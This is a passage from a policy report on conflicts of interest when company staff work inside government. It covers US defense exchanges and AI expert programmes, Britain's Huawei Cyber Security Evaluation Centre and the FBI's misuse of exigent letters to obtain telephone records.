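Before the placement, the main danger is that the engineer will favour the future host. If the engineer owns shares in the company or is discussing a permanent job there, section 208 applies straight away and the engineer must stay out of its bids. A temporary placement on Army pay less clearly counts as a job with the company, but a careful office would require recusal from the day placement talks begin. Procurement law also forbids the engineer to pass on rivals' bids or the Army's plans for judging them. The three-party agreement must also include a promise not to use information about the department's purchases improperly for the company's benefit.

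During 2027 the engineer is still a federal employee, so section 209 bars the company from paying a bonus for the work. Section 205 generally stops federal employees from acting as an agent for anyone else before the government, except as part of their official duties. The agreement should therefore say that winning contracts is not one of the engineer's duties, or somebody may later claim that it was. The engineer could still do harm without contacting the Army, by helping to write a bid. This is not representation, but it would be hard to do well without drawing on what the engineer knows about the Army's budget and preferences. The simplest protection is to place the engineer in a part of the company that does not work on Army bids.

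Under section 1599g, a company that hosts government procurement staff does not have a conflict of interest "solely because of participation" in the programme, so hosting alone does not disqualify it. A rival that lost a contract would need other grounds for a complaint, such as evidence that the official had passed on confidential information.

The engineer returns in January 2028 and owes the government two years of service, until the end of 2029. If the engineer owns no shares and is not negotiating for a job, section 208 no longer applies, and the federal ethics regulation on impartiality becomes more relevant. Under it, officials should stay out of specific matters involving an employer they have left within the past year if a reasonable person would question their fairness. The company never formally employed the engineer, but people would have the same doubts, so the Army should keep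 the company's bids away from the engineer throughout 2028.

The engineer may also know roughly what its work costs the company. Section 1905 limits whom the engineer can tell, but the government sends officials to companies partly to learn how they price their work. A company that wants to protect its margins should decide what to show an official before the placement begins.

If the company offers the engineer a permanent job in 2028, the engineer must stay out of matters involving the company while they negotiate. An engineer who accepted would have to repay the cost of the placement unless the department waived it. Section 207 would also apply in full. Congress lifted it only for company staff, so an Army engineer who moves to the company is under stricter rules than a company engineer who has just spent a year in the Army.

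### Technologists brought into government

The Army Reserve's Detachment 201 is the best-known attempt to borrow senior technologists. In June 2025 it commissioned four as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They could keep their jobs, and the Army expected about 120 hours a year from each. For all four combined, that is a little over a quarter of one full-time post.

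Their role was to advise on technology, and the value of such advice does not depend much on the hours worked. It is harder to ensure that the advice is independent. Palantir was already a large Army contractor, and OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in the same month. The Army said that the four would not share information with their companies or work on projects that could profit them or their companies. But senior executives can influence what the Army wants without discussing any contract. If they persuade generals that units need more AI software, their companies may gain along with their competitors.

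A broader plan, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, would create a pool of outside AI experts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, to "initiate efforts" within 120 days to set it up. That wording required very little by the October deadline. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the plan novel and untested, and expected problems with clearances, intellectual property and pay.

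The first sign of progress was a draft recruitment website, scout.gov, which OPM briefly published on 1 December 2026. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots, and Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026) retells its story. Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department during emergencies, including on where advanced models fail. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances and would probably serve as special government employees. An OPM spokesperson said that staff had published the draft in error but that it reflected the president's order. OPM was still working with ethics officials on the conflict-of-interest rules and had not announced any members.

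Under the draft, volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. The rule is sensible but could exclude the most useful people. If an OpenAI model failed inside a military system, the people who know most about it would be excluded because they work at OpenAI. The reserve might then turn to engineers from Google or Anthropic, whose employers could gain from a damaging verdict. It would be better for OpenAI to explain the failure openly as the interested company, and for reservists from universities and non-profit laboratories to check its account.

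Part-time advisers also need someone inside government to act on their advice. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told the Sun that outside advisers were a "band aid". The government's main civilian cybersecurity agency has lost about a third of its staff over the past year, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 overview by Horizon, which places technologists in federal offices.

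OPM's larger programme, the US Tech Force, hires technologists instead of borrowing them. It plans cohorts of 1,000 people for terms of one to two years, with agencies paying their salaries, and it drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a think-tank brief sympathetic to the administration. Around thirty companies support the programme, including OpenAI and xAI (Institute for Law & AI, *US Tech Force*). The companies can nominate their own employees and have promised to consider members for jobs afterwards (Fortune, 2026). A member who hopes to work for one of them has a reason to please it even before any job talks trigger section 208.

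### Hiring routes and their limits

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow an AI expert and share the cost with the home employer, but it does not cover for-profit companies. Congress passed it in 1970 to help federal, state and local governments share staff, and its list of eligible partners extends to universities, certain non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres. There is good reason to be wary of adding companies, since one could then place an employee in an agency that regulates it or buys from it, partly at public expense.

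GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* found that the agencies it examined used the Act infrequently, and that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on how the Act was used. Those agencies included NASA and the Defense Department, according to Federal News Network's *Time to breathe new life into government-industry exchange programs*.

The Institute for Law & AI compared the Act with two other routes for bringing in experts during an AI crisis. The table also includes the Defense Department exchange.

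| Route | Open to staff of AI companies? | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | No | Agency, home employer or both | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Yes | Agency, unless the expert agrees to work unpaid | No work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A, a hiring route that avoids the usual competition | Yes | Agency | No sharing of costs with the employer |
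| Defense Department exchange | Yes | Company | One department only, and no inherently governmental work |

None of the three hiring routes is fast enough for an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found that hiring routinely takes three to six months even through these quicker routes. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and Top Secret access to intelligence material can take six months to more than a year. The institute therefore recommended a reserve of experts whom the government clears and trains in advance, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The draft scout.gov adopts the idea of a reserve but calls for people who already have clearances, which would exclude many specialists at AI companies who have never done classified work.

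Pay is the other obstacle. In 2021 the Defense Department exchange accepted company staff only if they earned $172,500 or less, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000, according to Mahmood. Section 1599g sets no such ceiling, and pay is much less of an obstacle if the company keeps paying its employees' salaries during the exchange. Mahmood proposes extending the exchange to AI posts across the government.

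Shares are harder to deal with than salaries. Employees of AI companies often hold stock or options worth more than several years' pay, and few will sell them for a few weeks of public service. This makes recusal more practical than divestment for short placements, but a small agency may not have enough other work for someone who must avoid everything that affects a large AI company.

### Collin Burns and the federal AI testing centre

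Doubts about a person's ties to a company can persist after they resign. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier AI models and has since been renamed CAISSI. Burns was out within days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

A Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal says that Burns was forced out but gives no reason. At the time, Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in two lawsuits over whether the department could declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military systems. Bloomberg did not report that the connection with Anthropic counted against Burns, though one might guess so from the timing.

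Burns was not on loan, but the appointment would still have raised a conflict of interest. The impartiality rule would ordinarily have kept Burns out of decisions specifically about Anthropic for the first year, unless the department authorised an exception. Anthropic was one of the main companies whose models the centre tested, so a deputy would have had to take over an important part of the job.

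### Company engineers inside the NSA and the military

Anthropic engineers have worked inside a Defense Department agency despite the company's dispute with the department. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that about six of them were at the National Security Agency (NSA), helping it use the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. It was unclear whether they took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model, according to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*. The department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk only months before the report, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

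The industry calls such people forward-deployed engineers, meaning supplier staff who work at the customer's site to adapt the product to the customer's needs. The practice is old. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that cleared contractor staff have always worked alongside operators in offensive cyber programmes.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Under an agreement with the Department of War that it announced in February 2026, OpenAI supplies models for classified work through the cloud. The company said its cleared engineers would help the government use the models, and that cleared safety researchers would also be involved.

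Section 1599g makes a company employee on exchange count as an official under section 208 and the other ethics laws, so an exchange engineer could not advise the NSA to buy more of the home company's product. Those laws mostly do not apply to engineers who come in under a supplier's contract, because a contractor's employee is generally not an official. The NSA has to rely on the contract and the secrecy rules instead. A forward-deployed engineer may recommend the supplier's product every week, and the NSA should treat that advice as coming from a salesperson.

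NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under this rule, a company's embedded engineer can repair and adapt the model but should not be able to switch it off on the company's instructions.

The engineers can still see how the customer uses the model, which matters to companies that restrict some military uses. But if an engineer sees a breach of those restrictions in a classified operation, secrecy rules may prevent them from telling the company's chief executive.

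## The Huawei evaluation centre: cleared company employees answering to the state

In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where its own employees looked for security flaws in its products and reported them to the British state. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) examined equipment for British telephone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid all its costs, including salaries. The staff were not on secondment, but their first duty was to GCHQ, and later to the NCSC. The state vetted them, gave them security clearances and approved their programme of work.

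### Why Huawei paid for its own examiners

BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, told officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in supplying part of a £10 billion upgrade. The two companies signed a contract in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, through which parliamentarians oversee the intelligence agencies.

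Huawei's founder had been an officer in the Chinese army, and British intelligence officials thought the Chinese state might be able to use flaws in Huawei's equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. Huawei denied any direct link with the Chinese government or military. By 2010 other British operators were buying its equipment too, and the government suggested an evaluation centre. Huawei had a commercial reason to agree, since a good record in Britain might help it win over more hostile governments, such as those of the United States and Australia.

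In product evaluations, the centre's analysts examined equipment in isolation. In solution evaluations, they examined it as part of an operator's network, where the surrounding systems can make a flaw more or less dangerous. They also wrote software to search Huawei's code automatically, because there was too much to read. GCHQ told the committee that the equipment contained over a million lines of code and that nobody could be sure of finding everything. Operators therefore limited where they used Huawei's equipment and designed their networks to make attacks harder.

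### The objection that Huawei was policing itself

The committee had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it. When it learned that Huawei also ran it, the committee concluded that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide the necessary assurance, or to be seen to provide it.

GCHQ defended the arrangement with four arguments:

- Vetting had already kept some unsuitable people out.
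- The centre's director was a former GCHQ deputy director with 40 years' experience, who controlled hiring and the budget. No Chinese manager had a say in the technical staff's pay, bonuses or promotion.
- Employees could press Huawei's engineers in China to write better software, while outside contractors had too little influence.
- Employees could use Huawei's internal database of defects, which the company almost never opened to outsiders.

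The committee replied that better engineering would not protect Britain from deliberate flaws. It also pointed out that GCHQ had compared Huawei's employees with outside contractors, when the real alternative was GCHQ's own staff. The committee thought that Huawei's commercial reasons for keeping other companies out of the database would not apply to GCHQ.

This last reply is the weakest. GCHQ's other main job is to collect foreign intelligence, and an unrepaired flaw in equipment that operators use worldwide would help it do that. Huawei had at least as much reason to keep its defect list from GCHQ's staff as from a rival manufacturer. Still, the centre's employees were already reporting their findings to GCHQ, so replacing them might have changed less than either side implied.

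The committee also criticised the centre's slow start. Huawei did not begin releasing the code the centre needed until March 2012. Operators did not have to use the centre, and only three of the five with Huawei equipment did. The committee recommended that GCHQ employees staff the centre. If that proved impossible, it said, GCHQ should at least oversee the centre more closely, and the government should help choose its staff.

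### The government's reply and the Oversight Board

The UK Government (2013) agreed that the National Security Adviser, then Kim Darroch, should review the centre, and published the findings in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Darroch accepted that the arrangement "appeared to create conflicts of interest" but decided that the staff should remain Huawei employees. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for non-employees. Taxpayers might also face claims if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers.

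Darroch's main argument was that employment gave the staff complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Later evidence weakens this argument, because the staff lacked complete access for several years, although outsiders might have received even less. In 2011 the centre tried and failed to check that the code it was examining matched the software in British networks. Huawei's delivery team had been sending it only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

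The review also led to the Oversight Board, which began work in early 2014. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government departments, BT, Vodafone, Huawei's British subsidiary and the centre itself. The Board tried to work by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could make the decision, so Huawei had no veto. Each year the Board reported to the National Security Adviser on whether the centre was competent and independent.

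### Who hired and cleared the staff

GCHQ led recruitment for the three top posts: managing director, technical director, and director of solutions and programmes. GCHQ and Huawei reviewed the candidates together and rejected anyone unlikely to obtain a clearance. A joint panel chaired by GCHQ then interviewed the rest. The final choice had to be unanimous, so either side could block a candidate.

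The centre first used this process to replace its retiring managing director. Martin chaired the panel, which also included GCHQ's technical director and John Suffolk, Huawei's global cyber security officer and a former chief information officer of the British government. The panel chose David Pollington of Microsoft, who travelled to Shenzhen in January 2015 for Huawei to ratify the appointment. The government thought the process had taken too long and was too complicated, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*.

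The centre recruited for other posts itself, and GCHQ exercised control through vetting. Staff had to be British nationals and obtain DV, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. Vetting typically took six months, during which recruits worked only with cleared colleagues present and did not contribute directly to evaluation reports. The centre removed three recruits who failed DV in 2017 and one in 2018.

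This made it hard to find people. Some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaires, and in 2014 the centre had four vacancies and only 25 staff. By the end of 2019 it had 39 staff. Vetting also addresses only part of the problem that worried the committee. It can reveal debts, deceit or foreign ties that might expose someone to pressure, but it does little to predict whether an honest analyst will soften a report to please an employer.

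### Who set the work programme

The operators, the NCSC and the centre agreed on priorities, partly so that no operator could take up too much of the analysts' time. An NCSC technical director then approved the programme. The NCSC alone decided which products mattered to national security, and it wanted the centre to evaluate each one at least once every two years. Huawei could use the centre for customers in other countries only with the British government's agreement.

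These rules gave Huawei little opportunity to steer the analysts away from a weak product. However, auditors found two years running that the centre had no record of the NCSC approving its plan, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). The next audit found the approval on file.

### What staff could withhold from Huawei

From 2012 the centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. In rare cases, when a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei had to wait for the full details while the operators protected their networks, as happened in 2019.

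The centre's staff had a good reason to hide serious product faults from Huawei at first, although this would be misconduct in most companies. Chinese companies have a legal duty to work with their country's intelligence services, as critics of Huawei often point out, so a full report to headquarters could have told the Chinese state how to attack British networks before anyone had defended them. The staff could not wait long, though, because the operators needed Huawei to repair its software.

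In 2019 Huawei received three reports before the NCSC or the operators did, despite the rule on simultaneous reporting. The centre had rated all the issues in them as low impact. It then changed its software so that nobody could produce a report for Huawei unless a version for the NCSC and operators already existed.

### What the auditors tested and found

The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, at the British government's expense. It checked whether the rest of Huawei could exert undue influence through the centre's budget, personnel decisions, purchasing, work programme or reports, and whether Huawei was supplying what the analysts needed. The audits never found a major concern.

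| Year audited | Main findings |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Four staff still waiting for DV; bonuses set by Huawei's British managers; incomplete records of budget approval |
| 2017 | No record that the NCSC had approved the work programme; incomplete budget approval; weak tracking of spending; four late deliveries of hardware |
| 2018 | Late deliveries of code and equipment; no weekly progress reports; gaps in purchasing records |
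| 2019 | Eight late deliveries out of 57 requests; three reports that reached Huawei first; one error in a record of probation |

Most of these are ordinary administrative failings, but the finding on bonuses is more serious. GCHQ had assured the committee in 2013 that the technical staff were managed entirely within the centre. But the first audit found that Huawei's British management had been calculating the staff's annual bonuses, and that the centre's managers learned the amounts only after Huawei had issued them.

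The Board rated this as a low risk and arranged for the centre's managers to review future bonuses. That seems lenient, because a bonus is the easiest part of someone's pay for an employer to cut after an unwelcome report. There is no sign that Huawei did this. It also raised the centre's 2018 budget to 160% of the previous year's, although part of the increase paid for a move to a larger building.

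The audits were also narrow. The Board told Ernst & Young not to judge the quality of the testing, the security of the building and computers, or whether the arrangement was appropriate. The NCSC assessed the technical work and repeatedly called it "world-class". It was well qualified to do so, but it also chaired the Board and had a stake in the model's success. The Board could have paid a second laboratory to examine a few of the same products, then compared its list of flaws with the centre's. This would have shown whether the centre's analysts were missing or playing down problems, which an audit of budgets and bonuses could not do.

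### From sufficient to limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still concluded that the centre had fulfilled its obligation to provide assurance that any risks from Huawei's equipment were "sufficiently mitigated". In July 2018 the Board offered only "limited assurance". It blamed Huawei's engineering and said that the centre's staff were doing their job well.

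One reason for the change was that the centre often could not tell whether it was examining the right software. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into a binary, the file that actually runs on the equipment. The centre read the source code, so it needed to show that this code produced the same binary as the one in British networks. It did this in three steps:

1. Huawei supplied the source code and the tools for building it.
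2. The centre built its own binary.
3. It compared the result with the version Huawei had released and looked for an explanation of any differences.

A successful match is called binary equivalence. It shows only that the analysts have examined the software in use, not that the software is secure. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for the check to work reliably. The machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them. The centre had matched only one product by mid-2018, and no British operator could install that version. By the end of 2019 it had verified eight builds, but Huawei was still treating the task as a special project rather than a normal part of its development process.

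### Hundreds of flaws in 39 products

The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 the year before, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. These problems included default passwords, weak encryption and errors that an attacker could use to crash the equipment.

The most detailed public example concerns the software in a 4G base station, which connects mobile phones to the network. The centre compared two versions of the software, the later of which was supposed to include all of Huawei's improvements. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) reports the results.

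The earlier version contained 70 full copies and 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, a free software library for encrypting connections. The full copies came from four different OpenSSL releases. With so many copies, engineers who fix a flaw in one can easily miss the others. Huawei had made progress by the later version, which had six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

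The centre also counted how often the software used unsafe memory-handling functions, which can write more data than the available space holds and may let an attacker take control of the equipment. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions, but on a circuit board that handled traffic from the public network, they made up about 11%, 22% and 9% of the direct uses of three common types of function.

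In some places the source code gave a function a safe-sounding name and then defined it as the unsafe version, so a quick check would have suggested that the programmers were following the rules. The Board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". An outsider with only the finished equipment would have struggled to discover this, because the names appeared in the source code. This finding is the best evidence that access to Huawei's code was worth having, even if incomplete.

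The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects the centre had found. That judgement could not rule out a deliberate flaw among those the centre had missed. A skilled saboteur would also try to make a planted flaw look like a mistake. A hostile state might not need to plant any, since there were so many accidental flaws to exploit.

### Slow repairs

Huawei often repaired individual flaws once the centre reported them, but was much slower to change the practices that produced them. GCHQ's information security arm first demanded proper control of software versions and build tools in 2010. The centre described many of the remaining failings in a 2016 report. Huawei rejected its findings, and two years later the same problems remained across its product lines.

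In September 2018 the Board asked for a repair plan for just one product, the 4G base station. The deadline was 19 October, later extended to 26 October, but the document Huawei delivered mostly described how its processes were meant to work. Huawei got another four weeks and made no substantial progress. In November its directors approved a company-wide programme with an initial budget of $2 billion. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) presented the programme as its answer to the criticism. The Board welcomed the funding but noted that Huawei had not yet specified how it would use it.

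An old operating system caused similar trouble. Huawei had bought it from another company and built it into products that would remain in use after the supplier's normal support ended in 2020. The NCSC discovered the problem during a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017. Repairs in British networks began 18 months later, and by December 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. This was in line with their agreed plan, which allowed for the time needed to replace equipment across the country.

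In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and businesses to broadband, and operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei delivered a patch on time, but the patch included a new command that could switch off some of the product's other defences. The NCSC had also ordered Huawei to completely rewrite the faulty parts, but it rewrote only some of them.

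The last published report covered 2020. It found "considerable progress" in some areas but "no overall improvement" in Huawei's software engineering and security over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

### Honest reports without the power to act

The centre's employees seem to have been willing to criticise the company that paid them, although the committee had feared they would be too gentle with it. They reported hundreds of flaws, and their 2016 report was critical enough for Huawei to reject it. The Board's members, including the Huawei executives, unanimously approved the damaging reports of 2018, 2019 and 2020.

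The formal safeguards probably helped, and so did the staff's career prospects. Their clearances depended on the British government, and many of their likely next employers were in the British security industry, where a reputation for honest work mattered more than Huawei's approval. Examiners who expect to spend their whole career at the company have less protection from its pressure.

The NCSC argued that finding so many flaws showed the model "working properly". The model did detect flaws, but its purpose was to manage the risk, and the same underlying faults came back year after year. The NCSC had a better argument in that operators knew where the equipment was weak and could put other defences around it, as they did with the broadband flaws in 2019. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

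Neither the centre nor the Board could stop an operator from buying or using a product. One operator went ahead with a text-messaging system despite problems in the centre's evaluation, expecting to upgrade to a version that the centre could examine. It had not upgraded by the following year's report. In an emergency the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair equipment already in Britain, and did so once in 2019, but it did not consider this a sustainable way to manage the risk.

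The government could have attached a consequence to the findings by barring operators from installing a new version until Huawei had repaired the serious flaws in the previous one. Operators would have objected, with some justification, that delaying an update can leave other flaws open, but the government could have exempted urgent security patches. Huawei would then have lost sales by delaying repairs, whereas under the existing arrangement it mainly suffered bad publicity.

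The centre also had to help the company it examined. Its official objectives included supporting Huawei's research and development teams, and its analysts helped those teams with repairs. This made good use of the analysts' knowledge, but they sometimes had to judge repairs that they or their colleagues had helped to design. The committee's proposal to move the analysts to GCHQ would have reduced this conflict. Separate teams for advice and evaluation would have been less drastic but difficult to set up with fewer than 40 staff and a national shortage of specialists.

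### The 5G ban and the end of the published reports

In January 2020, after two reports in which the Board gave only limited assurance, the government still decided to let Huawei supply a restricted share of the less sensitive parts of British 5G networks. It reversed this decision in July, banning operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and requiring them to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

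The official reason for the reversal was a tightening of US sanctions in May 2020, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips made with American technology. The government also faced pressure from Washington and from its own MPs. The Oversight Board had no input into the decision.

US restrictions had already affected the centre. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to Huawei's British subsidiary, which included the centre, by adding the subsidiary to its Entity List. This delayed some purchases of testing tools. Huawei also began to replace American components, so the centre had to analyse unfamiliar hardware and might have had time for fewer products. Much of the centre's value lay in years of knowledge about Huawei's existing equipment, and that knowledge would be less useful for redesigned products. So although the sanctions prompted the ban, they and the poor engineering also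 made each other worse.

The centre continued its work after the ban. TechRadar's *UK experts criticise Huawei progress on addressing security issues* reported in 2021 that mobile operators could keep using existing Huawei equipment for seven years and that broadband providers were also still customers. But the government stopped publishing the Board's reports that year. According to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, The Telegraph attributed the decision to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reported that the responsible department did not comment and that the centre was still working in Banbury at the time.

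The reports still mattered while Huawei was on its way out of 5G, though the government might argue that they mattered less. Attackers can exploit old equipment until operators remove it, and Huawei has less commercial reason to spend money on repairs for a market it is losing. Publication had also put pressure on the company without revealing much that needed to stay secret. The Board had said that none of its reports from 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2020 needed a confidential annex.

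## Telephone staff in FBI offices and police offices in Chinese internet companies

The Huawei centre's staff examined a company's products, but two other placements, one American and one Chinese, brought investigators close to information about companies' customers. Those customers had no say in the arrangements and mostly did not know about them. Between 2003 and 2008, employees of three US telephone companies worked inside an FBI office, and FBI staff obtained records on thousands of telephone numbers from them without the required paperwork. In China, police have worked from offices inside major internet companies since 2006, and in 2015 the government announced plans for more of these offices.

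### The lawful ways to obtain call records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI needed to find out quickly whom the hijackers and their associates had telephoned. It arranged for a telephone company's fraud analyst to work in its New York office, where the analyst supplied records and helped interpret them. In 2003 staff from New York helped set up the Communications Analysis Unit at FBI headquarters, and employees of three telephone companies moved into its offices, where they could search their own companies' databases from their desks.

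The Justice Department's inspector general investigated the arrangement and published a long report in January 2010. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, summarised the findings for Congress that April.

The records showed which numbers a telephone had been in contact with, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally forbids telephone companies to give such records to the government. The FBI had three main ways around the ban:

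1. In a criminal investigation, it could obtain a grand jury subpoena through prosecutors. This is a written demand, and the company can ask a court to cancel it.
2. In a terrorism or espionage investigation, it could issue a national security letter, which also compels the company to hand over records. FBI staff had to write down why they needed the records and get approval from supervisors and lawyers. One of a small number of senior officials then had to sign the letter and certify that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation.
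3. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury, it could ask the company to hand over the records voluntarily. The company had to believe that the emergency was real.

None of these routes requires a judge's prior approval. A court normally becomes involved only if the company objects, so the customer's protection depends heavily on the FBI making a proper request and on someone at the company reading it.

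### Letters that promised a subpoena

At first the New York office used grand jury subpoenas. It then began giving the analyst "exigent" (urgent) letters as placeholders for later subpoenas. The practice moved to headquarters with the staff.

In a typical exigent letter, the FBI asked for records on a list of phone numbers "due to exigent circumstances" and said it had already sent subpoenas to the US Attorney's Office, which would serve them as soon as possible. The law did not provide for such letters. An agency could demand records with a subpoena or a national security letter, or it could explain an emergency and ask for help, but it could not demand records by promising a subpoena later.

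The headquarters unit issued at least 722 exigent letters covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers between March 2003 and November 2006, or nearly four letters a week. Some concerned urgent terrorist threats, but many did not involve an emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena.

FBI staff could not give Fine a good explanation for signing letters they knew to be untrue. Some thought somebody else had approved the wording. Others said they had inherited the practice, or that the telephone companies accepted the letters. Lack of training made this worse. Of the 29 unit employees investigators interviewed, 27 had little or no experience with national security letters.

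Telephone company employees sometimes wrote the exigent letters themselves and gave them to FBI staff to sign. The company was supposed to decide independently whether to comply with the government's request, but nobody was left to do that when its own employee had drafted the request.

### Post-it notes and "sneak peeks"

FBI staff soon began requesting records without even an exigent letter, by email, by telephone, in conversation and on Post-it notes. They made such requests for at least 3,500 phone numbers. The true total may be higher, but the FBI's records were too poor for the investigators to work it out.

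FBI employees also asked for "sneak peeks", in which they gave a telephone company employee a number and asked what the database held on it. The company employee might say only that the company had some records, or might also confirm who the subscriber was or describe how many calls the person had made in a given period, which area codes they had called and how long the calls had lasted. Sometimes company employees invited FBI staff to look at the records on their screens. One senior FBI counterterrorism official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room".

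The law protects a summary of someone's calls because it is information about that person. A sneak peek discloses this information even though no file changes hands, and even though it can seem a harmless way for the FBI to avoid preparing a formal request for records that do not exist. A peek also changes the purpose of any later request, because supervisors and lawyers are meant to judge whether the FBI has a good enough reason to look, and they cannot do that properly if somebody has already looked.

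Many of the requests did not specify a time period, so the FBI received more records than it would have obtained with national security letters, including some irrelevant to its investigations. Staff loaded many of the records into databases that authorised employees across the government could search.

Some of the worst abuses involved journalists. In three investigations of leaks to the media, the FBI sought reporters' telephone records or information about their calls without the attorney general's approval, which federal regulations require. It obtained them in two. In one case the records stayed in a database for more than three years, until the inspector general's investigators discovered that the FBI had obtained them improperly. A leak investigation is hard to present as a life-threatening emergency, so the pressure of fighting terrorism does not explain these requests.

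The informal requests also affected what the FBI told judges. The investigators reviewed 37 applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance in national security cases, and found five misstatements in four sworn declarations. Each misstatement wrongly named national security letters as the source of information that the FBI had obtained another way, such as through an exigent letter or a spoken request. The Justice Department decided that the errors would not have changed the outcome, but it notified the court.

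### What the inspector general blamed

FBI staff regarded the telephone companies' employees as members of the unit's "team". Fine concluded that working side by side had "blurred the line" between the FBI and the companies and, together with poor supervision, had contributed to the abuses. Every level of the FBI shared some responsibility, including its lawyers, who learned of the exigent letters in late 2004 but did not stop them and later approved a revised version.

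In 2006 the FBI also issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records it had already received, in some cases more than three years earlier. The law does not allow such letters to apply retroactively, and several lacked legally required certifications.

After the inspector general's first critical report in March 2007, the FBI banned exigent letters, trained its staff and moved the telephone companies' employees out of its offices, the last of them in January 2008. It also reviewed about 4,400 telephone numbers and deleted the records for nearly 20% of them. The inspector general did not recommend a permanent ban on shared offices, but said that if the FBI placed company employees among its own staff again, it should give them written guidance and training on how to handle requests for records.

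### The FBI's reply

Valerie Caproni, then the FBI's general counsel, accepted most of the criticism. In the House Judiciary Committee's record of the April 2010 hearing, *Report by the Office of the Inspector General* (2010), she calls the episode a "failure of internal control" and a wake-up call. She said that sharing an office had brought "huge benefits in terms of speed" but had broken down the controls on both sides. By her account, the telephone employees saw themselves as part of the fight to keep America safe, and FBI staff "lost that professional distance that they needed".

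Caproni also said, in partial defence, that there had often been a real emergency, in which the companies could lawfully have handed over the records without a subpoena. On this view, many of the requests broke the rules only because staff had used the wrong form.

That defence is probably right about some of the requests, but it is hard to test because the FBI did not record what the emergencies were. Emergency disclosures are voluntary, and the company has to believe that somebody is in danger. But by using the wrong form, the FBI told the companies that compulsory subpoenas were on their way, which gave them little reason to ask whether there was an emergency.

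The FBI later introduced a computer system that blocks a national security letter from going out until everyone who must approve it, including a lawyer, has done so. It was designing a similar system for emergency requests that would require agents to describe the emergency. It also set up an Office of Integrity and Compliance to look for similar problems elsewhere in the bureau.

Several members of Congress were unconvinced. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican, had written the Patriot Act, which expanded the FBI's powers after the 2001 attacks. He said "I feel betrayed" and accused the bureau of evading each new limit Congress imposed. Caproni replied that the exigent letters had begun before some of those limits existed and were not an attempt to avoid them.

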